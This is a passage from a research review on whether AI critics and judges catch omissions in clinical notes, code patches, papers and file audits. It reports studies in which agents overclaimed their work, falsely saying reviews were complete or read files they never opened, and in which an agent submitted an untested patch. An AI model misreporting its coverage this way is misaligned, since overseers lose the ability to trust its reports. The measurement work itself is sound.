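The pipeline is much worse at commissions. Its score for how many facts the note covers has a paired discrimination of 0.661 on commissions in the full test set, lower than that of any of the eight original judges. This is expected, since an invented examination finding doesn't remove any of the facts on the list. A hospital that used the pipeline would need a second judge to check for false statements.

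The single call doesn't have this problem. Its paired discrimination on commissions was 0.978, the highest in the comparison. But its flag is just a number below 10, while the pipeline names the missing fact and gives its severity. That makes the pipeline more useful as a critic, even though the single call flags more of the flawed notes. With one note per consultation, the pipeline costs about ten times as much, at $0.45 a note compared with $0.046.

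### Real notes and other limits

Fox and colleagues also ran both methods on 261 notes written by commercial AI scribes, taken from *One note in three*. The census had verified a natural omission in 87 of them and found nothing wrong in the other 174. With the rules unchanged, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of the others. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively.

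The false-alarm rates are probably too high, because under the census's strict standard, many notes that do lack something may have been counted as complete. After Fox and colleagues reset the single call's cut-off, it caught 32.2% at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. So the single call could still detect natural omissions, but it needed a new cut-off. When the pipeline flagged a note with a verified omission, it named that omission in 34 of 45 cases, according to a rough automatic match.

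Fox and colleagues ran most of the judges without reasoning to reflect the cost and speed limits of working systems. Current models often reason by default, so the eight judges' results may understate the performance available to a buyer today. Reasoning did not close the gap between the two types of flaw and may have widened it, because discrimination also rose on the 20 held-out commission pairs.

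The choice of model matters more for single notes than for pairs. Fox and colleagues reran two of the eight judges on a Gemini model, which scored 0.951 and 0.961 on commissions and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. Both judges still scored much lower on omissions, but the better one caught about 20% of them with false alarms below 4%, which none of the eight GPT judges managed. The Gemini model couldn't run with its reasoning off, so it's unclear whether the model or the reasoning made the difference.

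All the commissions come from an earlier build, while most of the omissions are newer. If the earlier flaws were more blatant, that would exaggerate the asymmetry, but two checks suggest that this isn't the main cause. Counting only the newly built omissions slightly widens the best judge's gap, from 0.305 to 0.329. And on errors from MEDEC, which physicians labelled independently, the same judge had a paired discrimination of 0.827. That is below its 0.939 on Fox and colleagues' own commissions, which may therefore be a little easy, but still far above its 0.634 on the omissions. No comparable outside check exists for the omissions.

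Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, and they designed the pipeline they recommend. They disclose this, and they have released the test set, the prompts and nearly all the judgements. Their finding that ordinary judges miss omissions is also unflattering to the judge in their own product. Their claim that listing facts fixes part of the problem deserves more caution, because a commercial interest would bias them toward it.

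### Omissions in medical advice

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is an independent study of whether models can tell complete answers to patients' questions from incomplete ones. The omissions arose naturally, when a chatbot left something important out of its answer, rather than through deliberate deletion.

DeLucia and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and the medical model OpenBioLLM as judges. They measured AUC, the chance that a judge rates a random complete answer above a random incomplete one. This is similar to paired discrimination, except that the two answers aren't versions of the same answer and may concern different questions. The AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, excluding one set-up with a circular design. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, a clinician would have had to read 90–92% of all the answers, which is no better than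 picking answers at random.

Adding worked examples to the prompt also raised Llama's recall of incomplete answers, from 4% to 47% on one dataset with a simple three-point scale. DeLucia and colleagues conclude that such changes make judges flag more answers without making them better at telling incomplete answers from complete ones. That holds overall, but Llama's AUC on this scale rose from 0.53 to 0.63, while GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

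The judges often gave the right verdict for a different reason. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician objected that the answer didn't warn against exercising with weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge said the answer lacked advice on when to seek help and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. If a test counted only verdicts, the judge would get credit for finding an omission it never mentioned.

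This study confirms Fox and colleagues' finding that judges are bad at recognising incomplete work, using a different task and different models. It can't confirm their finding that omissions are harder to recognise than commissions, because it includes no commissions. Its labels also rely on clinicians to different degrees. Clinicians noted the omissions in each MedExpert answer themselves, but for HealthBench they wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1 decided which ones each answer met.

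Among other methods, DeLucia and colleagues tried a checklist of closed yes-or-no checks specific to each question. For MedExpert, a model had to write the checklist, using two similar questions with clinicians' criteria as examples. The AUCs were 0.50 and 0.51, no better than chance.

The most likely reason is that the lists come from different sources. Fox and colleagues' pipeline copies its facts from a transcript, and the omissions in the test are facts from that transcript. A patient's question doesn't contain the warnings that a good answer needs, so the model has to supply them, and a model that would omit a warning from the answer may well omit it from the checklist too. Code review falls between these cases, because a critic can copy some items from the specification but has to supply the rest.

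### Research papers with thinner methods

Reviewers of a research paper have no transcript either. In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o remove or obscure essential technical details in 508 papers accepted at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. GPT-4o then reviewed the original and altered versions, scoring soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and the paper overall from 1 to 10.

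The soundness score didn't change significantly when a paper no longer explained its method, though it should have fallen, because readers had less reason to trust the results. The presentation score did fall significantly, and Li and colleagues conclude that the model wrongly scored missing substance as poor writing.

That reading is plausible, and a human reviewer might also call a vague methods section badly written. But the presentation score fell so little that the average change rounds to 0.00, and with 508 papers, a statistical test can detect a difference too small to matter. It is more telling that the missing details barely changed any score. Even the overall rating fell by only 0.07 points out of 10, which was not significant. How worrying this is depends on how much the edits removed, since a light edit to an accepted paper might not trouble a human reviewer either.

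Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o act as a meta-reviewer, which reads a paper with its reviews and the authors' reply and gives a final score. It scored the altered papers between 0.09 and 0.48 points higher than the originals, depending on the prompt. Papers to which GPT-4o had added typos and disorganised text gained almost as much, between 0.06 and 0.47 points, so the increase probably has little to do with the missing methods.

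## Tests on code patches that leave out required behaviour

Code has an advantage over clinical notes and research papers for testing critics, because anyone can run it. Guo and colleagues used SWE-bench's official tests to determine whether each coding agent's patch was complete, then asked other models to judge the same patches by reading them.

The reviewers were six language models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1. Each model voted "accept", "reject" or "uncertain" five times on each patch, and the majority vote became its verdict. Over-rejection, the study's false-alarm rate, is the share of acceptable patches that a reviewer rejects. An "uncertain" verdict counts as neither a catch nor an over-rejection.

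### A guard that lets 1 through

One of these patches is the Django guard from the first section. Django's `isnull` lookup finds records in which a field is empty or filled, depending on whether the programmer passes `True` or `False`. It used to accept other values too. Ericson, in *Prevent using __isnull lookup with non-boolean value*, reported that these worked in simple queries but silently went wrong in some that combine tables, and Django's developers agreed that they should raise an error. Given this task, GPT-5.4 added a guard:

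```python
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

Here `self.rhs` is the value the programmer passed. The guard stops a string such as `'false'` but lets 1 and 0 through, because Python treats them as equal to `True` and `False`. In the discussion under Ericson's report, the Django developer Mariusz Felisiak had proposed `isinstance(self.rhs, bool)`, which checks the value's type and stops all three. Felisiak also guessed that many people pass 1 and 0, so the agent's guard probably misses the most common cases.

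The agent wrote a test that passes in the value 1 and expects an error. That test would have exposed the flaw, but the agent never got it to run and submitted the patch anyway on its last turn. A reviewer sees a guard in the right place, a clear error message and a test that seems to cover the problem.

Llama accepted this patch by five votes to none when it saw only the issue and the patch. When it saw the full trace, which records everything the agent did, its majority verdict was "uncertain". It rejected the patch unanimously when it had organised notes about the patch, and again when it had the official test results. The notes included a warning that the guard's test could behave surprisingly for 0 and 1. But with such notes, Llama also rejected about three quarters of the acceptable patches in the main set of 154, so its correct verdict here is weak evidence that it understood the flaw.

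The official test may not isolate this flaw either. The change that closed Ericson's report only made Django warn about non-boolean values, and a later version made them an error. SWE-bench takes its tests from the change that resolved the issue, so the test may check for a warning and fail any patch that raises an error, including one with Felisiak's type check.

Other SWE-bench tests have similar problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't consistently solve. In 35.5% of them, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. A patch that fixes only the described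 bug does everything the task required, but it fails those tests and looks incomplete.

These percentages come from problems that a model found hard, so they don't apply directly to Guo and colleagues' patches. Still, some of the 76 omissions counted in GPT-5.4's work probably concern requirements that were never stated. A reviewer who accepts such a patch has made no mistake, but accepting it counts as a miss.

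### What the reviewers could see

Guo and colleagues tried out the types of evidence on a design set of 32 Django patches, of which 21 were acceptable and 11 were defective, including nine with omissions. Given only the patch, Llama accepted all nine omissions. GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defective patches, which matches three of the 11. Both models gave few false alarms because they accepted almost every patch. In separate sets, Llama accepted 64 of 137 submissions that contained no code changes, while GPT-4.1 answered "uncertain" for 126 of the 137.

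Giving reviewers the agent's full trace didn't solve the problem. Qwen 2.5 32B caught only 17% of omissions with the trace, and none of the six reviewers did best with it. This is understandable, since a case the agent never considered appears in neither the trace nor the patch.

For the third type of evidence, software organised the changed code, compared it with the task's requirements and listed possible missing work, but nothing checked whether these notes were true. With them, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defects in the design set (10 of 11) but also rejected 86% of the acceptable patches (18 of 21). The notes can flag good work as suspicious. For example, one correct patch drew a warning for changing a test file, which is a normal part of fixing a bug.

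The fourth type added the official test results. Guo and colleagues chose the better of two layouts for each reviewer on the design set, then tested it on the other 122 patches:

| Reviewer | Catch, unchecked notes | Over-rejection, unchecked notes | Catch, official results | Over-rejection, official results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
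| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With unchecked notes, the reviewers rejected acceptable patches almost as often as defective ones, except for Llama and Qwen 2.5 72B, which rejected acceptable patches slightly more often. Larger models weren't consistently better.

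The near-perfect scores on the right are weak evidence of an ability to find omissions, because the official tests also define the correct answer. A reviewer who reads that they failed only has to reply "reject", which a short script could do. Guo and colleagues therefore call this an upper bound on what reviewers could achieve with a reliable check. Even with the test results, Qwen 2.5 72B rejected nearly half of the acceptable patches. Guo and colleagues examined 198 of its wrong rejections from a rerun and found that 173 contradicted the evidence they cited, for example by claiming that the tests had failed while quoting a line showing that they had passed.

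### Deleting an import, an implementation or a branch

Real patches don't let a tester choose what is missing, so Guo and colleagues also planted omissions. They took correct patches from the projects' own developers and deleted one necessary piece from each, which gave them 34 cases of three kinds:

- In nine, they deleted an import, the line that makes code from elsewhere available. The patch still uses the imported name, so a surviving trace shows that something is missing, and an automatic checker can find it.
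- In ten, they deleted an implementation but kept its interface. Other code can still call the function, but the function no longer does its job.
- In 15, they deleted a branch, which handles one particular case. The program still runs, and nothing in its syntax suggests a gap.

The unchecked account function from the first section is closest to the third kind. When software produced the evidence, reviewers caught the missing imports but only 27% of the missing branches.

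Guo and colleagues then added a note to the evidence that named the missing piece, which they knew because they had deleted it. The catch rate on the 15 missing branches rose to 1.00 for all four reviewers they tested, from 0.53 for GPT-4.1, 0.40 for Qwen 2.5 32B, 0.13 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.07 for Llama. Adding the same section but leaving it empty didn't produce this gain, so the gain came from naming the missing piece.

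Even a small model can therefore use a correct hint. Llama went from catching one missing branch to catching all 15, so its earlier misses didn't come from treating such gaps as unimportant. But the experiment gives no evidence that any reviewer can find the missing item without help, since the people who removed it told the reviewer what it was.

The hint is also stronger than closed checks like those in Fox and colleagues' clinical pipeline, which leave the answer open. The note stated that the item was missing, and all 15 patches did lack it, so a reviewer could score perfectly by believing the note. A fairer test would also name items that are present, to see whether reviewers look for them before rejecting the patch. The results with unchecked notes suggest that many wouldn't. Guo and colleagues also report that false alarms were again a problem when a model proposed the missing pieces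 without knowing the answer.

The agents' own reports are another possible source of hints. They revealed 19 of 24 planted omissions, but a report can reveal an omission only if the agent has detected it and reports it honestly. The agent that wrote the Django guard apparently hadn't detected that the guard would let 1 through.

### A pipeline without the official tests

A company reviewing a new patch has no official tests for it. Guo and colleagues therefore built a pipeline that has to produce its own evidence:

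1. It rejects any submission that changes no code.
2. It rejects a patch that introduces an error an automatic checker can find, such as an undefined name.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a test after reading the issue and the patch. The pipeline keeps the test only if the original program fails it because the requested behaviour is missing. It then accepts the patch if the patched program passes, and rejects it otherwise.
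4. If the first three steps don't settle the matter, Llama reviews the patch and the evidence, again with five votes.

On 121 patches that were not used in its design, the pipeline caught 76% of the defective patches and rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. On 59 submissions by a Gemini agent, the figures were 80% and 67%. Users would soon stop trusting a reviewer that rejects two thirds of good work, even with respectable catch rates.

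The catch rates also include empty submissions, which the first step rejects automatically. Without the empty submissions, the pipeline rejected about 72% of the defective GPT-5.4 patches, only slightly more than the 66% of acceptable patches it rejected.

Llama had to review 85 of the 121 patches in the last step, and it caused 19 of the 21 false rejections. The generated tests were more reliable, but mainly when a patch failed them. The pipeline rejected some patches for failing these tests, and 82% of those were defective. Only 30% of the patches it accepted for passing were acceptable, which is about the same as the rate among all patches in this set that changed any code. Passing the tests was therefore almost no evidence that a patch was complete.

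Generated tests can also leave out required behaviour. For one Django task, the pipeline wrongly accepted the agent's patch because the generated test covered only part of the behaviour that the official tests required. The test had failed on the original program and passed on the patch. For another, the generated test required more than the issue described, and the project's correct fix failed it.

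### Defects that reached users

The deleted branches are artificial, and Guo and colleagues' natural flaws all come from AI agents. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on defects that had reached real software projects. It started from SWE-bench issues, traced each one back to the pull request that introduced the defect, and asked AI systems to review that pull request. The projects had already merged these changes, so unlike a collection of bugs caught in review, the benchmark can include defects that the original reviewers missed, provided that somebody reported them later.

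The reported results cover 174 defects. The two best systems used GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, each with a second stage that told the model to look for bugs it had missed. They found 33.7% and 33.0% of the defects, averaged over three judge models. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found 8.1%. The judges compared each comment with a description of the defect, so a reviewer could get credit for reporting a missing check even if its comment was on an unexpected line.

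These scores can't show how well the systems find omissions, because the benchmark's categories don't separate missing code from wrong code. Its "structural" category, which contains 144 of the 174 defects, covers missing paths through a program, but also incorrect logic, arithmetic errors and unreachable code. Another category combines wrong, missing and extra features. GPT-5.2 found none of the seven defects in that category, but Pereira and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from so few.

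The benchmark may also have lost omissions during its construction. Claude Opus 4.5 first sorted the issues by whether a more careful review might have prevented them. Claude was prompted to class fixes for incorrect behaviour as preventable, and new features and enhancements as unpreventable. But people often describe missing behaviour as a feature request. Django's developers labelled the `isnull` problem first a bug, then a new feature and finally a cleanup. A filter based on this distinction could keep or discard the same omission depending on how somebody described it. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may exclude defects that a human reviewer could catch.

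The next step may remove more omissions. To find the pull request behind a defect, they ran `git blame`, which shows the change that last touched each line, on the lines that the fix modified. They discarded any case that didn't trace to exactly one pull request. But a fix for an omission can consist entirely of new lines, which leaves no modified lines to trace. The method might use neighbouring lines instead, though the paper doesn't explain how it treats such fixes. Together, the filters reduced 500 issues to the 174 used in the tests, and the paper doesn't report how many of the discarded cases were omissions.

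The benchmark also has no clean pull requests, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. It does measure the percentage of a system's comments that are useful, but missed defects don't lower that percentage. Gemini Code Assist did well on this measure, with 78% of its comments rated useful, even though it found so few of the known defects.

### Files that nobody opened

A reviewer's report can also fail to say what the reviewer didn't examine. If a security review doesn't mention a file, a reader may assume the file is fine when nobody opened it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens.

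Twelve models received five review tasks: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release check, a set of mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog. Each task had 100 to 519 files, few enough to fit in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every commercial model. Each model was also asked to report the scope of its review, so hiding a gap in coverage counts as an omission flaw under the task's own instructions.

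Smyth and colleagues checked the record of each agent's actions to see which files it had read. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. By this lenient measure, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). A judge model then compared each agent's report with the list of unread files. The agent falsely claimed that its review was complete in 52.8% of the 774 incomplete reviews, didn't disclose the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%.

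In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. An omission can be harder to spot than a false claim like this. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, but didn't mention that it had left 85 of them unopened.

These rates aren't necessarily typical of everyday use, because the tasks were meant to be demanding and simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Still, every model misled the reader in more than half of its incomplete reviews, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

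In a second experiment with six of the models, requiring agents to share the work with subagents (further copies that each handle part of a task) reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but misleading reports fell from about 46% of all runs to about 30%, so a user would still have been better off with subagents.

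An agent can open a file and still not notice what is missing from it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one faulty proof on its own and asked it to sign off on the proof. Only the faulty step lacked a justification, yet in the reports that approved the proof, the model wrote that every step had one. It also restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if it had read the expected argument instead of the actual one.

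### Why recall doesn't measure this silence

Each task also contained between one and four planted defects, so Smyth and colleagues could compare what a report disclosed with how many defects it found:

| Type of review | Runs | Planted defects found |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 67.6% |
| Incomplete, gap not disclosed | 213 | 58.0% |
| Incomplete, claimed to be complete | 409 | 41.8% |
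| Incomplete, gap admitted | 152 | 23.2% |

Among the incomplete reviews, those that disclosed the gap had the lowest recall. The disclosures probably didn't cause this, since many came from the proof task, where the defects were hardest to find. But a developer who chose between critics by recall alone could prefer one that doesn't disclose its gaps.

Recall depends only on the planted defects. In the release check, these were in four of 221 files, so a critic could leave any of the other 217 unread without lowering its score. Planting more defects would make it more likely that leaving a file unread would lower the critic's score. But recall still wouldn't show whether the critic had told its user about the unread files, because it measures only how many of the planted defects the critic reported.

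In the release check, GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 5 each found two of the four defects, GPT-5.6-terra in the run that left 85 files unopened and Opus 5 in a review that left 54 unopened. The Opus 5 review was much more useful. According to its report, it had read about 100 files in full and only searched the rest for particular patterns, which it listed. A user would therefore know which files still needed a proper review.

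## Why the reference list is itself incomplete

A test of how many omissions a critic finds can't count an item that the writer of its reference list forgot. Clinicians and language models both leave items off such lists, sometimes many.

### Clinicians' notes as answer keys

In medicine, clinicians' notes seem to provide ready-made reference lists. Public collections of consultations include these notes, and researchers often score an AI-written note by comparing it with the clinician's. Before building their own test, Fox and colleagues had a model compare clinicians' notes with the consultation transcripts. They used 53 notes from PriMock57, a British collection in which doctors see actors playing patients, and 45 from ACI-Bench, an American collection of simulated visits.

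Each of the 98 notes differed from its transcript in at least one way that could change how a reader understands or manages the patient. PriMock57 notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies, and ACI-Bench notes averaged 7.1. Missing facts were the largest group in both, at 310 of 566 and 185 of 320. The notes also contained errors and unsupported statements, and some presented a guess as a fact. When one doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

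The 100% figure is less informative than it looks, because a single model did the audit under a strict standard and PriMock57's notes are terse by design. Human reviewers found fewer problems, but omissions were again the majority. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco et al., 2022), five GPs listened to the PriMock57 consultations and corrected five notes for each, without being told that a doctor had written one of the five. In the doctors' notes, the GPs found an average of 3.9 omissions and 1.3 incorrect statements. The counts may be lower partly because the study focused on the section that records the patient's own account.

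### What a gap does to a critic's score

Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, and both the AI-written note and the clinician's reference note leave it out. If a critic reports the missing allergy, its report is correct but counts as a false alarm because it matches nothing in the reference. Overlooking the allergy doesn't lower a critic's recall.

Let *g* be the share of the real omissions that the list includes, *a* the critic's recall on those, and *b* its recall on the omissions that the list lacks. Then

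true recall = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *b*,

but the test measures only *a*. It overstates the critic's recall by (1 − *g*) × (*a* − *b*). If the critic finds listed and unlisted omissions equally often, the measured recall is correct and only its precision suffers. If the critic tends to overlook the same things as the person or model that wrote the list, its recall looks too high.

In the following invented example, a note lacks ten important facts, and the reference list includes six of them. Each critic makes five reports, all correct.

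| Critic | Listed omissions found | Unlisted omissions found | Measured recall | True recall | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds both equally often | 3 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Shares the list's gaps | 5 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 83% | 50% | 100% |

The critics are equally good, but the test strongly favours the one that shares the list's gaps.

Lists of known bugs are also incomplete, sometimes severely. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had coding agents search 20 open-source projects for bugs and compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched. But a panel of model judges examined a sample of the unmatched findings and confirmed 84% as real bugs, and a human grader mostly agreed with the panel. Paina and colleagues estimate that a critic that found exactly the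 bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years would still have a measured precision of only 26% to 47%.

Counting every unlisted report as correct would be a mistake too. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the current pace, maintainers would leave more than two thirds of the agents' valid findings unfixed for at least a decade, so many of those findings may not matter much. In DeLucia and colleagues' study of medical answers, 50–81% of the model judges' "incomplete" verdicts that clinicians disputed concerned gaps that weren't clinically essential.

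More work doesn't necessarily bring an expert list closer to completeness. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 136 issues in 50 pull requests. It reports that each new pass over the same pull requests found real issues the previous one had missed, with no sign of levelling off. In 41 cases, at least three AI review tools raised the same concern, but it wasn't on the list. These included two omission flaws, a missing check that a value existed and a failure to remove unsafe code from web content before displaying it. Agreement between tools doesn't prove that a concern is valid, since they may share biases, and some of the 41 concerns were minor. The list also had at least three wrong or debatable entries, including one about a method that the programmer had left unimplemented on purpose.

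*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counts every finding that isn't on the reference list as a false alarm, including correct reports of flaws that nobody planted. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) avoids this by not reporting precision, but then its scoring doesn't penalize a critic that objects to everything.

A critic is particularly at risk of missing the same flaws as the reference list when a similar model wrote the list. Paina and colleagues found that, within the same type of bug, the findings from different runs of one model overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch, made up 18% of the maintainers' fixes but only 8% of the agents' findings. A list compiled by agents would therefore contain too few of these omissions, and another agent could score well against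 it without finding them.

### When a model writes the list

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues compare two things a model can do with a set of acceptable answers. It can judge whether one candidate belongs to the set, or it can enumerate the whole set. If *S* is the correct set and *L* is the list that the model writes, then

set recall = number of items in both *L* and *S* ÷ number of items in *S*

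set precision = number of items in both *L* and *S* ÷ number of items in *L*.

A missing item lowers recall and a wrong item lowers precision. F1 combines the two, as in AbsenceBench.

In the simplest task, a model saw 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either listed every word that fitted (enumerating) or answered yes or no about each word separately (judging). From the smallest to the largest of four Qwen2.5 models, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for enumerating. The smallest model often listed words that weren't among the 15, but copying errors can't explain the whole gap. When the 14-billion-parameter model filled in true or false for every word on a form, its enumerating score rose from 0.40 to 0.53, still well below its 0.76 for judging.

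Chen and colleagues also had models write test suites for short programming problems. The Qwen models judged individual solutions well, with F1 between 0.74 and 0.90, but their suites accepted only 19–42% of correct solutions. Many suites tested for the wrong output or for behaviour nobody had asked for. One required an error message for malformed input, which the specification never mentions, and so rejected the benchmark's own solution. Anyone who used that suite to count omissions would count the missing check as a flaw in correct code.

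The writer of a reference list has to think of every required item, much as the writer of an answer key has to think of every acceptable answer. A gap in the key causes right answers to be marked wrong, while a gap in the reference list lets an omission go unnoticed.

Rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer, are closer to reference lists. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best automatic method recovered 53.8% of human experts' criteria, starting from broad criteria that people had chosen. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which covers financial research, had more encouraging results. The simpler methods it tested named between 47% and 95% of the experts' criteria, although even the best of them gave the experts' values for less than half. Naming the criterion may be enough for counting omissions, because a rubric that requires a growth figure without giving the correct number can still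 show that a report lacks one.

### Reviewing the list

Models are much better at removing wrong entries from a list than at adding missing ones, so a second model checking the reference list may still miss gaps. Chen and colleagues tested this with 240 answer keys, each containing words that WordNet, a lexical database, lists as synonyms. Reviewers saw three versions of each key: unaltered, with two wrong words added, and with two right words deleted. They could propose words to remove or add.

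| Reviewer | Planted extra words caught | Deleted words recovered | Unsupported additions per unaltered key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The largest model recovered more of the deleted words, but it also proposed about five times as many unsupported ones. Some of those may have been good, because WordNet is incomplete too. For "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies", it lists only "archetype", "original" and "pilot". Many English speakers would also accept "master" or "prototype", but the test counts both as errors.

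To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the 15-word lists, where a program can determine the right answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reviewed the keys and could see all 15 words and the rule. It caught 94% of the extra words and recovered 64% of the deleted ones, but it also proposed removals for 64% of the correct keys and additions for 54%. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for extra words and 9 for deleted ones, and the 9 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The subtraction is equally harsh on removals and additions, because any change to a correct key counts against the model, while it gets credit only for naming the right word.

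This asymmetry exists because a reviewer has to think of a missing entry before judging whether it belongs. Even a reviewer who always judged correctly couldn't confirm that a list was complete without considering every possible entry or knowing how many there should be. Repeated reviews that mostly delete entries will therefore make a list more accurate but no more complete.

Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a system that had produced 43,227 school test questions. Its fill-in-the-blank questions needed a key listing every acceptable answer. Among 2,586 failures on open-format questions, an automated judge attributed 316 to answers missing from the key and 33 to wrong answers in it, a ratio of about 10 to 1. But when the judge reassessed failed questions of this kind, it gave the same verdict only 25% of the time, and no human has checked its diagnoses. The system had also reviewed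 its own keys, and this review tended to remove wrong answers, so the ratio may not hold for first drafts.

Training a model on a faulty key also harms the model. Chen and colleagues trained a small model by rewarding answers that appeared in a key. In a number task where the model-written key had a recall of 0.93, the trained model was 1.9 percentage points less accurate than one trained on the correct key. In the synonym task, where the key's recall was 0.51, the gap was 18.5 points. The larger figure is less reliable because WordNet supplied both the "correct" key and the final grades. Most of that gap also seems to have come from wrong answers in the key, not from correct answers it lacked.

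### Where a rule is available

Most of Chen and colleagues' results come from single answers without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1's enumerating score on the word lists rose from 0.67 to 0.98, which closed the gap with its judging score. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.88 to 0.96, nearly closing its own gap.

Models could also write the rule as a short program that picked out the words, instead of listing the words themselves. The three Qwen models that tried this scored between 0.98 and 1.00, including the smallest, which had scored only 0.26 when it listed the words itself. These models could express the rule but had trouble listing every word that fit it.

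But the prompt had given them the rule, so they only had to restate it. Whoever writes a test suite has to work out the required behaviour from a description, and reasoning helped less reliably there. It raised the F1 of Opus's suites from 0.65 to 0.86, while GPT-5.1's score went from 0.56 to 0.48, a change within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues didn't test reasoning on synonyms, where no rule exists. Most reference lists for real work resemble these harder cases, since no short rule generates everything a note about chest pain should contain.

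### Safer sources for a list

A mechanical rule, where one exists, is the safest source for the reference list because software can apply it to every case. For example, a rule that every function must check permission before deleting a record would expose the account function that lacks this check. But the resulting list is complete only for that rule, and somebody still has to think of the rule.

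Executable tests don't depend on a reader noticing a gap, but they cover only behaviour their author thought to test. They can also be too strict, as some SWE-bench tests are. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) therefore treats a pass on its hidden tests as a benchmark label, not a guarantee that the program is correct.

Running a suite on a solution known to be correct exposes invented requirements. When Chen and colleagues discarded every suite that rejected the reference solution, the share of correct solutions rejected by the Qwen models' suites fell from 58–81% to about 5% or less. Only 20–39% of the suites survived, though replacing wrong expected outputs with the reference solution's outputs made many of the others usable. This method can't reveal a missing test, because a suite that never tests permissions will accept the correct account function. A tester would also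 need to run the suite on a version without the permission check.

A source document, such as a transcript, gives the list's author something to copy from. Fox and colleagues had a model extract facts from consultations they had written, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts on their own lists. It also found 13 important facts they had left out, mostly advice about when to seek help and relevant symptoms that the patient didn't have. Recall was high partly because the extracted lists were longer, averaging 42 facts to the authors' 24. The model did worse on real recordings. With the first version of the prompt, 19 of the 57 PriMock57 lists still had material errors after revision, some because the model had turned garbled audio into confidently stated facts. Fixes to the prompt, the input and the checking rules reduced the number to four. Even a perfect list extracted from a transcript can't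 include a question that the doctor should have asked but didn't.

For requirements that no document states, the best option is to have several experts write lists independently. One expert's list depends heavily on personal habit. The GPs in Moramarco and colleagues' study agreed less about the number of omissions in a note than about the number of incorrect statements, partly because some wanted thorough notes and others wanted only the most important facts. Pooling the experts' lists fills gaps in each one, and the number of experts who name an item roughly indicates how necessary it is.

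Repeated answers from one model are a weaker substitute. Pooling the largest Qwen model's answers from 16 attempts at the word lists raised recall from 0.54 to 0.84. The model's recall was about 0.98 when it judged the words one at a time, so the pooled answers still left out words it could recognise as correct.

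## How to build a test of recall for missing items

A tester who has a reference list can measure recall of omissions directly. The method is to take work that contains everything on the list, remove one item from each copy, and count how often a critic names what is gone. In order, the steps are:

1. Fix the standard that the work has to meet.
2. Write the reference list from that standard, and have somebody else audit it.
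3. Grade the items by importance.
4. Remove one item from each copy of the work.
5. Verify that the item is gone and that the copy still reads naturally.
6. Add copies with matched commission flaws, and keep an intact copy as the clean twin.
7. Show the critic one copy at a time, without the original or the list.

Several of these steps are harder than they sound. Fox and colleagues provide the best record of the difficulties, having logged how they built their test of clinical notes, including their failed attempts.

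### From a standard to a graded list

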